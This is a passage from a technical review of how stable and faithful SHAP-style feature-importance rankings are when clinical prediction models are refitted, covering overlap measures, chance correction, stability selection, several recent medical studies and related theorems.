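Top-*k* overlap compares only the *k* highest-ranked features in each list, and researchers often measure it with the Jaccard index. In the example, the index is 0 for the top feature, 1 for the top two, 1 for the top three and 0.6 for the top four, where the lists share three of the five features that appear in either. A researcher who chose *k* after seeing these results could therefore report no overlap or complete overlap. The choice of *k* should depend on how people will use the list, so if the doctor's screen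 shows three reasons, *k* should be 3.

Spearman correlation and top-five overlap can disagree about which model's feature rankings are most stable, as an example from outside medicine shows. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of seeds. A linear model had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.917, while two tree ensembles averaged 0.76 to 0.79. The tree ensembles had the highest overlap in their top five features, at 0.80 and 0.76. They gave many features almost no importance, and the order of those features changed from seed to seed, which lowered the Spearman correlation. The overlap is the better guide for someone who will read only the top of the list.

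None of these measures records direction. Two models can both rank sodium third even if high sodium raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other. Sign agreement is the share of features whose scores have the same sign in both models for the same patient. Half would agree by chance if positive and negative scores were equally likely, so 60% is a poor result. Global rankings based on absolute values discard the signs. Scheda and Diciotti criticise this loss in an earlier study that used repeated cross-validation.

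The coefficient of variation for a feature's importance is its standard deviation across refits divided by its mean. If lactate has a mean importance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its coefficient is 20%. A minor feature with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005 has a coefficient of 50%, although its importance varies only a tenth as much. One should calculate the coefficient from absolute importances, since signed scores can average close to zero and make the ratio very large.

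Averages over many refits can also hide disagreement between models. A mean rank of 3 may belong to a feature that is always third, or to one that is first in half the models and fifth in the rest. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), for example, blood pressure ranked at the top in one model of an ensemble and at the bottom in others. Plotting each feature's ranks across the models shows this disagreement.

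### Training sets that share patients

Refitted models agree partly because they are trained on many of the same patients. With *k* folds, each training set contains *k* − 1 folds and any two training sets share *k* − 2, so the shared fraction is (*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1). With 1,000 patients and ten folds, each model trains on 900 patients, and any two models share 800 of them.

| Resampling method | Distinct patients in a training set | Share of them also in another training set |
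|---|---|---|
| New seed only | 100% | 100% |
| Ten folds | 90% | 89% |
| Five folds | 80% | 75% |
| Bootstrap | about 63% | about 63% on average |
| Random halves | 50% | 50% on average |
| The two halves of one split | 50% | 0% |

The 63% figure, which *RoSHAP* (2026) also gives, follows from drawing with replacement. Some patients are therefore repeated, so if the model is tuned within a bootstrap sample, copies of one patient can land in both the tuning and the validation part. Splitting by patient prevents this.

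High agreement in ten-fold cross-validation thus shows that a ranking survives replacing about a ninth of the training patients, whereas refitting the model at a new hospital would replace all of them. Agreement between models trained on separate halves of the data may understate the deployed model's stability, because models trained on half the data are usually less stable than one trained on all of it. No resampling scheme avoids both problems, and a study should at least report how much the training sets overlap alongside the agreement.

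Overlap also makes it hard to calculate a confidence interval. In *k*-fold cross-validation the average error comes from *n* patients, but their errors are not independent. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimate of this average's variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. The true variance is

$$\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

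where *m* is the number of patients in a fold, σ² is the variance of one patient's error, ω is the covariance between errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. The three weights add up to 1.

Bengio and Grandvalet show that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of two errors. The expected value of each product is σ², ω or γ, plus the square of the mean error. No estimator can be unbiased, because the weights would have to add up to 1 to reproduce the formula and to 0 to cancel the squared mean error. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't solve the problem, because the new results come from the same patients and so are not independent of the old ones.

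The theorem concerns prediction errors, but importance scores averaged over folds come from the same overlapping training sets. In the study of cognitive stages, the most important blood marker had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.106 ± 0.005, a 95% interval calculated from the spread of the 15 folds as if they were independent. Each repeat of cross-validation narrows such an interval without adding any patients. Bates and colleagues tested the equivalent intervals for prediction error in a simulation with 90 patients and 1,000 features. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, when they should have missed it 10% of the time. The ± 0.005 is probably best read as the precision of the average over these 15 overlapping refits.

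### Agreement that would happen by chance

Two top-ten lists can't differ much when a model has few features. If it has 12, each list leaves out two, so at most four features are missing from one list or the other, and at least eight appear in both.

| Features shared by two top-ten lists out of 12 | Probability if both lists are random | Jaccard index | Chance-corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|
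| 8 | 68% | 0.67 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 30% | 0.82 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1 | 1 |

A Jaccard index of 0.82 looks impressive, but almost a third of random pairs would reach it or exceed it.

The last column uses an index from Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*. They listed five properties that a measure of stability should have, such as reaching its maximum only when all the lists are identical and having a constant expected value when the lists are random. None of the 15 measures they reviewed had all five. The Jaccard index failed only on chance agreement. Their own index has all five properties and is defined as

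$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d}s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)},\qquad s_f^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

Here *d* is the number of features, *M* is the number of lists, *k̄* is their average length, and *p̂_f* is the share of lists that contain feature *f*. The variance *s_f²* is zero for a feature in every list or in none, and largest for a feature in half of them. The denominator is the average variance expected from random lists of the same length.

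When two top-ten lists drawn from 12 features share nine features, two others appear in only one list each. Each of those two has *p̂_f* = 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, and the other ten features have a variance of zero. The numerator is the mean variance across the 12 features, 1/12, or 0.083. The denominator is 10/12 × 2/12, or 0.139, so the index is 1 − 0.083/0.139 = 0.4.

Nogueira and colleagues rate values of their index below 0.40 as poor and above 0.75 as excellent. They borrow this scale from research on agreement between raters because their index is mathematically the same as Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of whether several doctors sort patients into the same categories. Here the refits replace the doctors, and the features replace the patients. The equivalence with kappa also provides confidence intervals. However, the formula for these intervals treats the feature lists as independent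 samples, so when the lists come from one resampled dataset, the interval mainly reflects the number of refits.

*Ensemble learning approach with explainable AI for improved heart disease prediction* shows why chance matters, reporting a top-ten overlap of about 0.79 to 0.88 between folds for the Cleveland heart disease data. The widely used version of that dataset has 13 predictors. If the study used those 13 and measured overlap as the shared fraction of ten, random lists would average 0.77. The rankings were more stable than that comparison suggests, with a Kendall τ of about 0.74 to 0.79, where random rankings would average zero. Correcting for chance matters much less when there are many candidates, because two random top-ten lists from 1,000 genes share only 0.1 genes on average.

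The index treats every feature as equally different from every other. If half of the refits choose systolic blood pressure and half choose diastolic, it counts this as full disagreement, although a clinician may see little difference between the two. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (2019), by three members of the same group and other colleagues, returns to correlated features.

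Random lists are a rather weak comparison, since real refits share patients and many algorithms favour some kinds of feature regardless of the outcome. Decision trees, for example, tend to favour features with many distinct values, which offer more places to split. A better comparison is to shuffle the outcomes among the patients, so that no feature has any systematic relation to them, and rerun the whole procedure, including feature selection and tuning. The researcher should shuffle once and use that dataset for all the folds, so that two training sets still share chance patterns as well as most of their patients, as in the real analysis. Shuffling separately for each fold would make the baseline too low.

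Suppose the real refits have an average Spearman correlation of 0.70. If 99 shuffled datasets mostly give values around 0.10, the stability depends on a relation between features and outcome. If they give values around 0.65, most of the stability would have appeared without any such relation. The test takes a lot of computation, since 99 shuffles with 50 refits each require 4,950 fits. A model that relies on a leaked identification number would pass easily, because the number is related to the recorded outcome.

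### Stability selection

Counting how often refitted models select a feature can also lead to a guarantee about false findings. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) proposed running the same selection method on random halves of the data and keeping the features chosen in a large share of the runs. They consider 100 runs sufficient, and found that results change little when the required share is between 60% and 90%.

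Their example used 115 bacterial samples and the activity of 4,088 genes. They left six genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the rest across the samples, which turned those genes into noise. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. They then counted how often the lasso selected each gene across random halves of the samples, and at least four of the six real genes stood out clearly. All six did when they also randomly varied the penalty on each gene.

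The guarantee is a limit on the expected number *V* of false selections:

$$E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

where *p* is the number of features, *q* is the average number chosen in one run, and π is the threshold. With 1,000 genes, 20 chosen per run and a threshold of 90%, the limit is 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. On average, at most half a gene on the final list would be false. For a clinical model with 12 features and a top-ten list, it is 100/(0.8 × 12) = 10.4, which is useless because it exceeds the length of the list. Even with three features per run, the limit is still 0.94.

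The theorem's first main assumption is that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing, which is easy to accept. The second is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, which roughly means that the method is equally likely to pick any of them. This second assumption often fails in medicine. Suppose urea predicts an outcome and creatinine adds nothing once urea is known. Creatinine is then irrelevant in the theorem's sense, but the method will pick it far more often than an unrelated feature, such as the day of the week, because creatinine is correlated with urea. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, but report that the limit held up well in their examples with real data.

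Shah and Samworth removed both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* (2011) by running the selection on both halves of each split. In exchange, their limit covers a different kind of error, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains. It restricts how many features reach the final list despite having a low probability of selection in a single run. An irrelevant feature that the algorithm often selects, like creatinine in the example, may not count as an error.

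These limits are also loose, so a researcher who wants few false selections often gets a very short list. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, derived limits that are orders of magnitude tighter by averaging over the settings of the selection method, whereas original stability selection takes the maximum. Melikechi, Dunson and Miller (2024), in *Nonparametric IPSS*, extended this to models without a fixed formula. They selected every feature whose importance in a random forest or boosted trees exceeded a cut-off, and varied the cut-off. They used the importance scores that tree models produce during training and left SHAP values to future work.

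Many medical studies count how often each feature is selected, as stability selection does, but without its theoretical guarantee. *Comparison of the LASSO and Integrative LASSO with Penalty Factors (IPF-LASSO) methods* (2024) observes that researchers often use stability selection only to stabilize their results, with a threshold that isn't optimal. *Resting-State Magnetoencephalography Functional Connectivity in Cervical Spondylotic Myelopathy*, a study of brain activity in people with a compressed spinal cord, called a feature stable if it was selected in at least four of five folds (80%). Melikechi and colleagues point out that the existing theorems require subsamples of half the data, but each training set in this study held 80%. The study also calculated its SHAP values after cross-validation, on a random sample of the available observations, so they were not out-of-fold attributions.

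When stability selection's limit on false selections holds, it concerns which features are related to the outcome in patients. In a linear model, a false selection is a selected feature whose true coefficient is zero. The true coefficient depends on the population, not on any fitted model. The limit can therefore support a claim that a feature is relevant to the disease, but it doesn't measure how faithfully an explanation describes a model. A hospital's model could rely heavily on a feature that stability selection rejects, and an explanation that left the feature out would misdescribe the model.

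## What refitting has shown on patient data

Several recent medical studies refitted a model and found that its feature rankings barely changed. One other study found much weaker agreement, and in another it is unclear whether the researchers refitted the model at all. The figures are hard to compare because the studies used different measures, resampled different things and ranked anywhere from five features to more than a hundred.

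### High agreement in three diabetes studies

Syed, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis*, predicted diabetes by combining four boosted-tree models, which build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They used one dataset of 2,000 patients from a Frankfurt hospital and another of 768 people. Each dataset has nine attributes, apparently eight predictors and the diagnosis. They computed SHAP values in each of five folds and compared the order of the top five features between folds using Kendall's τ, which averaged 0.92 for the Frankfurt data and 0.88 for the smaller dataset. Glucose and BMI were the top two features in every fold.

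With five features, swapping two adjacent features in the ranking lowers τ by 0.2, and five folds give ten pairwise comparisons. If four folds gave the same order and the fifth swapped one pair, four of the ten comparisons would score 0.8 and the average would be 0.92. If two folds shared the same swap, the average would be 0.88. The difference between the two datasets could come from one swap in one fold, which is far too little to show that the larger dataset made the ranking more stable.

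The top features also had widely separated mean absolute SHAP values, which in the Frankfurt data were 0.42 for glucose, 0.28 for BMI and 0.19 for a family history score. Gaps of that size are unlikely to close when a quarter of the training patients change. Syed and colleagues conclude that the stability supports using SHAP explanations for clinical interpretation. But glucose should rank first however often one refits the model, simply because it partly defines the diagnosis being predicted. The Frankfurt patients counted as diabetic if their fasting glucose was at least 126 mg/dL, if a test of long-term glucose was high, or if a doctor had already diagnosed them.

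*High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three studies. It covers 908,673 adults with diabetes in Andalusia, Spain, and predicts who will develop chronic kidney disease from age, sex and history of up to 80 other conditions. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves together. Its importance scores come from those curves, so the result concerns refitting but not SHAP.

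Ortuño and colleagues repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times, which gave 100 models, and compared their rankings using a version of Kendall's τ that penalises disagreement near the top more heavily. The median was above 0.9. High agreement was to be expected, because each model's training data covered up to about 654,000 people and any two models shared roughly nine-tenths of them.

Ortuño and colleagues mainly wanted to test artificial patient records, and this part of their study is more informative about stability. They trained a generator on the real records, used it to produce several artificial cohorts, and fitted the same type of model to each. Models refitted within an artificial cohort had a median agreement above 0.9, about as high as models refitted on real patients. When the researchers compared the artificial-data models with the real-data models, the median fell to between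 0.71 and 0.75, depending on the cohort. They consider this strong agreement, but refitting only within an artificial cohort would not have revealed the difference.

The artificial cohorts contained too many women and had the wrong rates of some rare conditions, and these errors affected every refit within a cohort. Real hospital records are also distorted, for example by which patients get tested. Rankings from refits on one hospital's records may therefore agree more closely with each other than with a ranking from another hospital.

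In *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, Salim and Ibrahim (2026) used the records of 101,766 stays at 130 American hospitals to predict whether a patient with diabetes would return within 30 days. They retrained a boosted-tree model with 55 predictors on 100 bootstrap samples and listed the ten features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values each time. Several features appeared in all 100 lists, which chance cannot explain, since a random list of ten would include any given feature only 18% of the time. The leading predictors included the number of earlier hospital visits, the number of diagnoses and the length of the stay.

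This model had an AUC of only 0.664, where guessing would give 0.5. A weak signal can still show up reliably in 100,000 records, so the low AUC is compatible with the stable ranking. Salim and Ibrahim conclude that the explanations are robust and do not reflect sampling noise, which seems right for the features that made every list. They also acknowledge that the model mostly picks up patients' past hospital use rather than their underlying risk. The data lack likely causes of readmission, such as whether patients take their medication, and refitting on the same records cannot add them.

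The ranking looks somewhat better than it is, for two reasons. The bootstrap sampled hospital stays, not patients, so a patient with several stays would often remain in the sample when one of those stays was left out. The dataset also included stays that ended in death, and the type of discharge was one of the predictors. Patients who died could not be readmitted, so the model could learn a pattern that has nothing to do with diabetes care, and it would learn that pattern again in every refit.

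### Low agreement in glucose forecasting

Xie and Tummala (2025), in *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics*, found much lower agreement when they forecast blood glucose 30 minutes ahead. Their data came from six people with type 1 diabetes who wore glucose sensors for eight weeks. The sensors took a reading every five minutes, and each person had between 12,692 and 14,771 usable samples. Xie and Tummala built 113 predictors from the glucose readings, insulin doses, meals, heart rate and time of day.

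One glucose-forecasting study compared six types of tree ensemble and divided the data by time. Each model trained on the readings up to a certain date and forecast the next period. Five such splits gave five SHAP rankings for each model type. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings ranged from 0.49 for XGBoost to 0.68 for CatBoost, both boosted-tree methods. In the standard test the forecasts were good, accounting for 76% to 84% of the variation in glucose.

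If the importance scores roughly follow a normal distribution, Spearman correlations of 0.49 and 0.68 correspond to Kendall values of about 0.34 and 0.49. Two refits would then put between 67% and 75% of all pairs of features in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. Xie and Tummala describe the stability as reasonable and incorrectly interpret the figures to mean that about half of the relative rankings stay the same from fold to fold.

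### What explains the gap

| Study | Data | Predictors | Refits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | 2,000 and 768 people | 8 | 5 folds | Kendall 0.92 and 0.88, top five only |
| Ortuño and colleagues | 908,673 people | About 80 | 100, from repeated ten-fold cross-validation | Weighted Kendall above 0.9 |
| Salim and Ibrahim | 101,766 hospital stays | 55 | 100 bootstrap samples | Several features in every top ten |
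| Xie and Tummala | 6 people, about 13,000 to 15,000 samples each | 113 | 5 splits by time | Spearman 0.49 to 0.68, all features |

The gap is larger than it looks because Kendall's τ and Spearman's correlation are on different scales. A τ of 0.92 means that two refits put 96% of pairs in the same order, compared with 67% to 75% in the glucose study. The choice of features matters more. Syed and colleagues compared the five most important features, which were well separated, whereas Xie and Tummala compared all 113, most of which probably contributed very little.

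Suppose two refits put the first 25 of 113 features in exactly the same order and the other 88 in random order. The expected Spearman correlation is

$$1-\frac{88\,(88^2-1)}{113\,(113^2-1)}\approx 0.53$$

which is the value that Xie and Tummala report for one of their six ensembles. A correlation of this size is therefore compatible with perfect agreement on every feature a doctor would ever look at. They don't report top-five overlap, but they do note that the same kinds of feature led the ranking in each fold: the last three glucose readings, active insulin, recent carbohydrates and the hour of the day. The glucose models might have looked nearly as stable as the diabetes models if both studies had used the same measure.

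But the measure and the number of features can't be the whole explanation, because Xie and Tummala ran the same test on air pollution in Beijing. They used the same six types of ensemble, the same kind of split and between 113 and 214 predictors. All six had more stable rankings than in the glucose study, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.78. Yet their 24-hour-ahead forecasts accounted for at most 8% of the variation in pollution. Xie and Tummala conclude that stable feature importance does not guarantee reliable predictions.

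They attribute much of the movement in the glucose rankings to correlation. Two glucose readings taken five minutes apart are nearly the same, so a model can rely on either, and the two can swap ranks without affecting the forecast. This explains swaps among the glucose readings well, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the whole difference from the pollution study. That study's predictors also included long series of past readings, although readings an hour apart are presumably less alike.

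Time may also have affected the rankings. A person's meals and activity can change over eight weeks, whereas the pollution data covered more than four years. When each training period extends the previous one, the first model learns from far fewer readings than the last. Both effects would make the rankings differ more than in ordinary cross-validation, where the training sets are equal in size and mix all periods.

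Larger samples didn't consistently give more stable rankings across these studies. The dataset of 768 people had a τ of 0.88, while the data with thousands of readings per person had the lowest agreement in the table. But 13,000 readings from one person contain much less information than 13,000 patients would, because each reading closely resembles the one before it. They also carry no information about how the ranking would change with different people. To isolate the effect of sample size, a researcher would have to shrink a single dataset gradually and keep everything else the same.

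Xie and Tummala recommend that doctors rely on groups of features, such as recent glucose trends, instead of the exact order of individual features. This advice is sensible and easy to test. Because SHAP values are additive, a researcher can sum the values for all the recent glucose readings for each patient, rank the groups, and check whether the ranking stays the same when the model is refitted. If it does, the instability came mostly from how the model divided credit among nearly identical features.

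### The pneumonia study and its "robust" rankings

The researchers in the previous four studies clearly trained new models. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* (Coppola, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret. It covers 206 children admitted to three Italian hospitals with a common bacterial pneumonia, 42 of whom needed oxygen. The best of nine models, with a cross-validated AUC of 0.97, was a support vector machine, which separates two groups of patients with a boundary that can be curved.

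To check the SHAP values, Coppola and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from a training set of 165 children. They required a stable feature to meet three conditions:

- It had to be in the top ten in at least 90% of the samples.
- The coefficient of variation of its importance had to be below 30%.
- Its effect had to have the same direction in at least 85% of the samples.

All five leading features passed: C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), lactate dehydrogenase (a marker of tissue damage), the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two types of white blood cell), the percentage of neutrophils, and respiratory distress. Coppola and colleagues conclude that the rankings are "robust and not artifacts of specific data splits or sampling variability".

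Whether the evidence supports this depends on whether they retrained the model on each bootstrap sample. They write that they "computed SHAP values for the top-performing model (SVM)" and then ranked the features, but they never mention retraining, whereas Salim and Ibrahim state that they retrained their model. If the model stayed fixed, all 100 rankings came from one trained model, and the only changes were in which children contributed to the averages and in the explainer's random sampling. Such a test can show that the average scores don't depend on a few unusual children, but not whether a model trained on other children would rely on the same features.

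Coppola and colleagues report coefficients of variation of 12% to 18%, but these figures do not establish whether refitting contributed to the variation. For a fixed model, the coefficient of variation of an average over 165 children is about the coefficient for individual children divided by √165 (about 12.8). If the standard deviation of individual scores is about equal to their mean, the result is about 8%. The excess could come from refitting, but it could also come from a few children with very large scores or from sampling noise in KernelSHAP, which they ran with only 100 background rows.

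The researchers also don't state how many features remained after they reduced dozens of candidate variables using clinical judgement, statistical associations and the lasso, and they name only ten. The first stability condition means little if few remained. With 11 predictors, a random ranking would place any given feature in the top ten 91% of the time, which is enough to meet the condition.

The reported result is stricter than the stated condition, because the five leading features ranked in the top *five* in 98 to 100 of the samples. Even with only ten predictors, a random ranking would place any one feature there just half the time, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. However, a fixed model whose leading features are well ahead of the rest would be expected to produce the same result. The variables also appear to have been selected once, before the resampling, so even a true refit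 would have left out the variation due to selection.

Two of the five features, neutrophil percentage and the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, measure nearly the same thing, and refitted models often divide credit between such features differently. It would be impressive if both stayed in the top five through 98 or more refits with about 34 oxygen cases in the training set, but unremarkable if the model was never refitted. Respiratory distress has a different problem. The hospitals generally followed guidelines that recommend oxygen for children with marked respiratory distress, so part of what the model learned is probably the rule doctors used to decide the outcome.

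Coppola and colleagues do have some evidence from separately trained models. The same features ranked highest by SHAP in the support vector machine, logistic regression and two boosted-tree models, so the ranking is less likely to be a peculiarity of one algorithm. But all four models learned from the same children and preselected variables, so their agreement cannot rule out "sampling variability" either. To support the word "robust", the researchers would need to repeat the variable selection and training in every bootstrap sample, explain the same group of children each time, and report how many predictors competed.

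### A study that limited its own conclusions

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pretreatment prognostic nutritional index and immune status*, took the opposite approach with even fewer patients. They studied 92 women with cervical cancer who had chemotherapy before surgery. In 60 of them, the tumour shrank by at least 30% after the chemotherapy. A random forest predicted this response from five features, including the prognostic nutritional index, which combines blood albumin level with lymphocyte count.

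Li and colleagues used five outer folds repeated 20 times, retuned the model within each training set, and calculated out-of-fold SHAP values. The nutritional index had the highest mean absolute SHAP value. But the model's average AUC was 0.902 on training patients and 0.739 on held-out patients. The difference of 0.163 exceeded the limit of 0.10 they had set in advance, so they labelled the model unstable. They presented the SHAP results only as a description of the model's behaviour, and drew no conclusions from them about causes, treatment or even the direction of a feature's effect.

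Li and colleagues' restraint is reasonable for 92 patients, but they relied on the gap between training and validation AUC, which is a sign of overfitting and doesn't measure the stability of explanations. Random forests often predict their training patients almost perfectly, even when they also do well on new ones. The nutritional index could have ranked first in all 100 refits despite the gap, and a model with no gap could divide credit between two correlated features differently in each refit. Li and colleagues could have used the 100 models they already had to report how often each feature ranked first.

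Li and colleagues' evidence that the nutritional index is related to treatment response does not depend on SHAP. In an ordinary logistic regression that adjusted for cancer stage and tumour size, each additional point on the index was associated with about 15% higher odds of a response (95% confidence interval 3% to 30%). This is direct evidence from patients, but only of an association, and they call for a prospective study at several hospitals before anyone uses the index in practice.

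### When the prediction itself is unstable

Refitting a model can change a patient's predicted risk as well as the feature attributions. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) distinguish four levels at which predictions can be stable: the average risk, the distribution of risks, the risks of subgroups and the risks of individuals. A stable average risk doesn't guarantee stable individual risks, which matter most to a patient.

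In one simulation, half of the population had the outcome, one predictor was related to it, and ten others were pure noise. Researchers fitted a lasso model to each of 1,000 training sets of 100 people, then applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 new people. The average predicted risk was fairly steady, lying between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of the models. But for one person whose true risk was about 0.5, the predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. With training sets of 5,000 people, the predictions for such a person still varied by about 0.1 on either side of the true value.

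SHAP scores for that person must be unstable too, because they have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. If the base value is 0.50 in both models, the scores add up to −0.36 in the model that predicts 0.14 and to +0.35 in the model that predicts 0.85. The total changes by 0.71, so with 11 features at least one score must change by 0.06 or more. The same is true of any explainer whose scores add up this way. The explanation would also switch from why the person's risk is low to why it is high.

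This variation comes from the random seed as well as from the training patients. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared the effect of changing the patients with that of changing only the seed. They trained each model 100 times in each condition and measured the spread of predictions for each test patient. They also counted how often two of the models put the same patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. Their clinical data came from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments, and the outcome was death within 30 days.

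For neural networks with many more parameters than training patients, changing only the random seed could shift a patient's predicted risk about as much as drawing a new training set did. Logistic regression was considerably more stable, though its overall accuracy was often similar. The differences mattered most near treatment thresholds, where a small change in risk can reverse a recommendation. Standard accuracy measures did not reveal this instability. In a simulation with 500 training patients, every model had an average accuracy between 72.4% and 73.8%.

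Syed and colleagues used the same random seed for every model, so their τ of 0.92 reflects only changes in the patients. That may not matter much for boosted trees, but for a large neural network, fixing the seed could leave out half of the variation. If the effects of the seed and the patients were independent and equally large, varying both would make the spread of predictions about 41% wider than varying either one alone.

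Miller and Blume warn that explanations of such models may also reflect an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. Explaining an unstable prediction is largely futile for a doctor who wants to learn about the patient, since another equally accurate model might give the opposite reasons. It is still useful for someone checking the deployed model, because a faithful explanation can expose a fault such as the leaked identification number, whatever other models would have predicted.

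The argument also does not carry over directly to global rankings. In Riley and Collins's simulation, a one-standard-deviation increase in the one real predictor raises the log-odds of the outcome by 2. By a rough calculation, the standard error of that effect with 100 people is about 0.4 in an unpenalised regression, and the noise variables' estimated effects would mostly lie within 0.5 of zero. The real predictor should therefore rank first in nearly every model, even though individual risks ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. The order of the ten noise variables below it would be close to random.

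Averaging over patients doesn't remove all the noise, though. Global importance uses absolute values, so a useless variable scores above zero unless the model drops it. In the same rough calculation, each of the ten noise variables would have about a tenth of the real predictor's importance on average. A reader who saw only one ranking from a small study could easily mistake the highest-scoring noise variable for a minor risk factor.

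Global rankings can also be unstable when predictions are stable, as with the glucose readings that swap ranks without changing the forecast. In the bootstrapped models mentioned earlier, built on Framingham heart study data, the rank of blood pressure varied widely. Researchers therefore have to measure the stability of both rankings and predictions, but this takes little extra work. Riley and Collins recommend repeating the whole model-building process in, for example, 1,000 bootstrap samples and reporting the average difference between each person's original and refitted predictions. Researchers who do this can then run the explainer on the same models to see how much the rankings change.

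## What can be proved about stability and faithfulness

Most of the refitting studies treated agreement between rankings as support for the explanation, but how much support it gives is partly a mathematical question. Simple arguments show that a stable explanation can be badly wrong and that a faithful one sometimes has to be unstable. Several recent theorems make these conflicts precise, although some are weaker than the titles of their papers suggest.

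### Stable but wrong

A high stability score cannot establish faithfulness by itself. The program that prints "lactate, age, pulse rate" for every patient can print the same list for every refitted model. Every measure of agreement, including Nogueira and colleagues' chance-corrected index, then reaches its maximum even though the program never uses the model.

Shuffling the outcomes would expose this particular program, since its rankings would agree just as well on shuffled data. An explainer that does respond to the model but has a systematic error is harder to catch. Let φ be the correct score for a feature in one fixed model, and let φ̂ be the explainer's estimate, which varies from run to run. The average squared error is

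$$E\bigl[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\bigr]=\bigl(E[\hat\phi]-\phi\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)$$

The first term on the right is the square of the bias, which is how far off the explainer is on average. The second is the variance, which is how much the estimates scatter around their own average. Repeated runs give an estimate of the variance but no information about the bias, because the scatter can be computed without knowing φ.

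Suppose the correct score for lactate is 0.20. One explainer's scores average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another's average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first has a mean squared error of 0.15² + 0.01² = 0.0226, about nine times the second's 0.05² = 0.0025, but a stability check would rank the first higher. If the full training data is the intended background, Hwang and colleagues' cluster centres are a real example, because they made reruns agree but usually changed the top three features.

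### Why faithful scores sometimes have to change

Each refitted model has its own correct score for a feature. Suppose lactate's correct score is 0.15 in one refitted model and 0.25 in another. A faithful explainer must report different scores for the two models. An explainer that reports 0.20 for both looks more stable, but it is wrong by 0.05 each time.

For any explainer, if the correct scores in two models differ by *D* and the reported scores differ by only *s*, then at least one reported score is wrong by at least (*D* − *s*)/2. This is because the two errors must add up to at least *D* − *s*. When refitted models rely on different features, a perfect stability score is therefore evidence against the explainer.

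A comparison of rankings alone cannot show whether high agreement comes from similar models or from an explainer that misses their differences.

### A theorem about rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a version of this conflict for rankings of collinear features. They write φ_j(*f*) for the global score of feature *j* in model *f*, such as its mean absolute SHAP value, and define three properties that a ranking might have:

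- It is faithful to a model if it places *j* above *k* whenever *j* has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair of features, it places one above the other.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with scores adding up to the prediction, although other papers use the word for that. The theorem assumes that among the possible models there are two, *f* and *f′*, that order a pair of collinear features differently:

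$$\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)\quad\text{and}\quad\varphi_k(f')>\varphi_j(f')$$

Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They prove that when the property holds, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model at once.

The proof is short. Suppose urea scores higher than creatinine in *f*, and creatinine scores higher in *f′*. A complete ranking has to put one ahead of the other. If it puts urea ahead, stability requires the same order for *f′*, but faithfulness to *f′* requires the opposite. If it puts creatinine ahead, the same contradiction arises with *f*. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the proof language Lean.

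Their definition of faithfulness is too strict to support their summary of the result as "pick two". It requires urea above creatinine for *f* and creatinine above urea for *f′*, so a single fixed ranking fails whether or not it is complete. Completeness matters only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, in which a ranking may tie features but must never contradict a model's scores. A ranking that ties urea and creatinine is then faithful and stable, but not complete.

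The theorem takes the scores as given, so a ranking counts as faithful if it agrees with the scores φ_j(*f*), whether or not those scores describe what the model does. If the scores came from the program that always prints the same list, the Rashomon property would fail, and that list would be faithful, stable and complete by these definitions. For the mortality model that did not use BMI, a ranking that followed the conditional Shapley values would count as faithful even though it gave BMI some credit. The theorem therefore limits how well one ranking can summarise the scores of many models. It does not show that SHAP is unfaithful to any of them, and Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly.

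### When collinear features trade places

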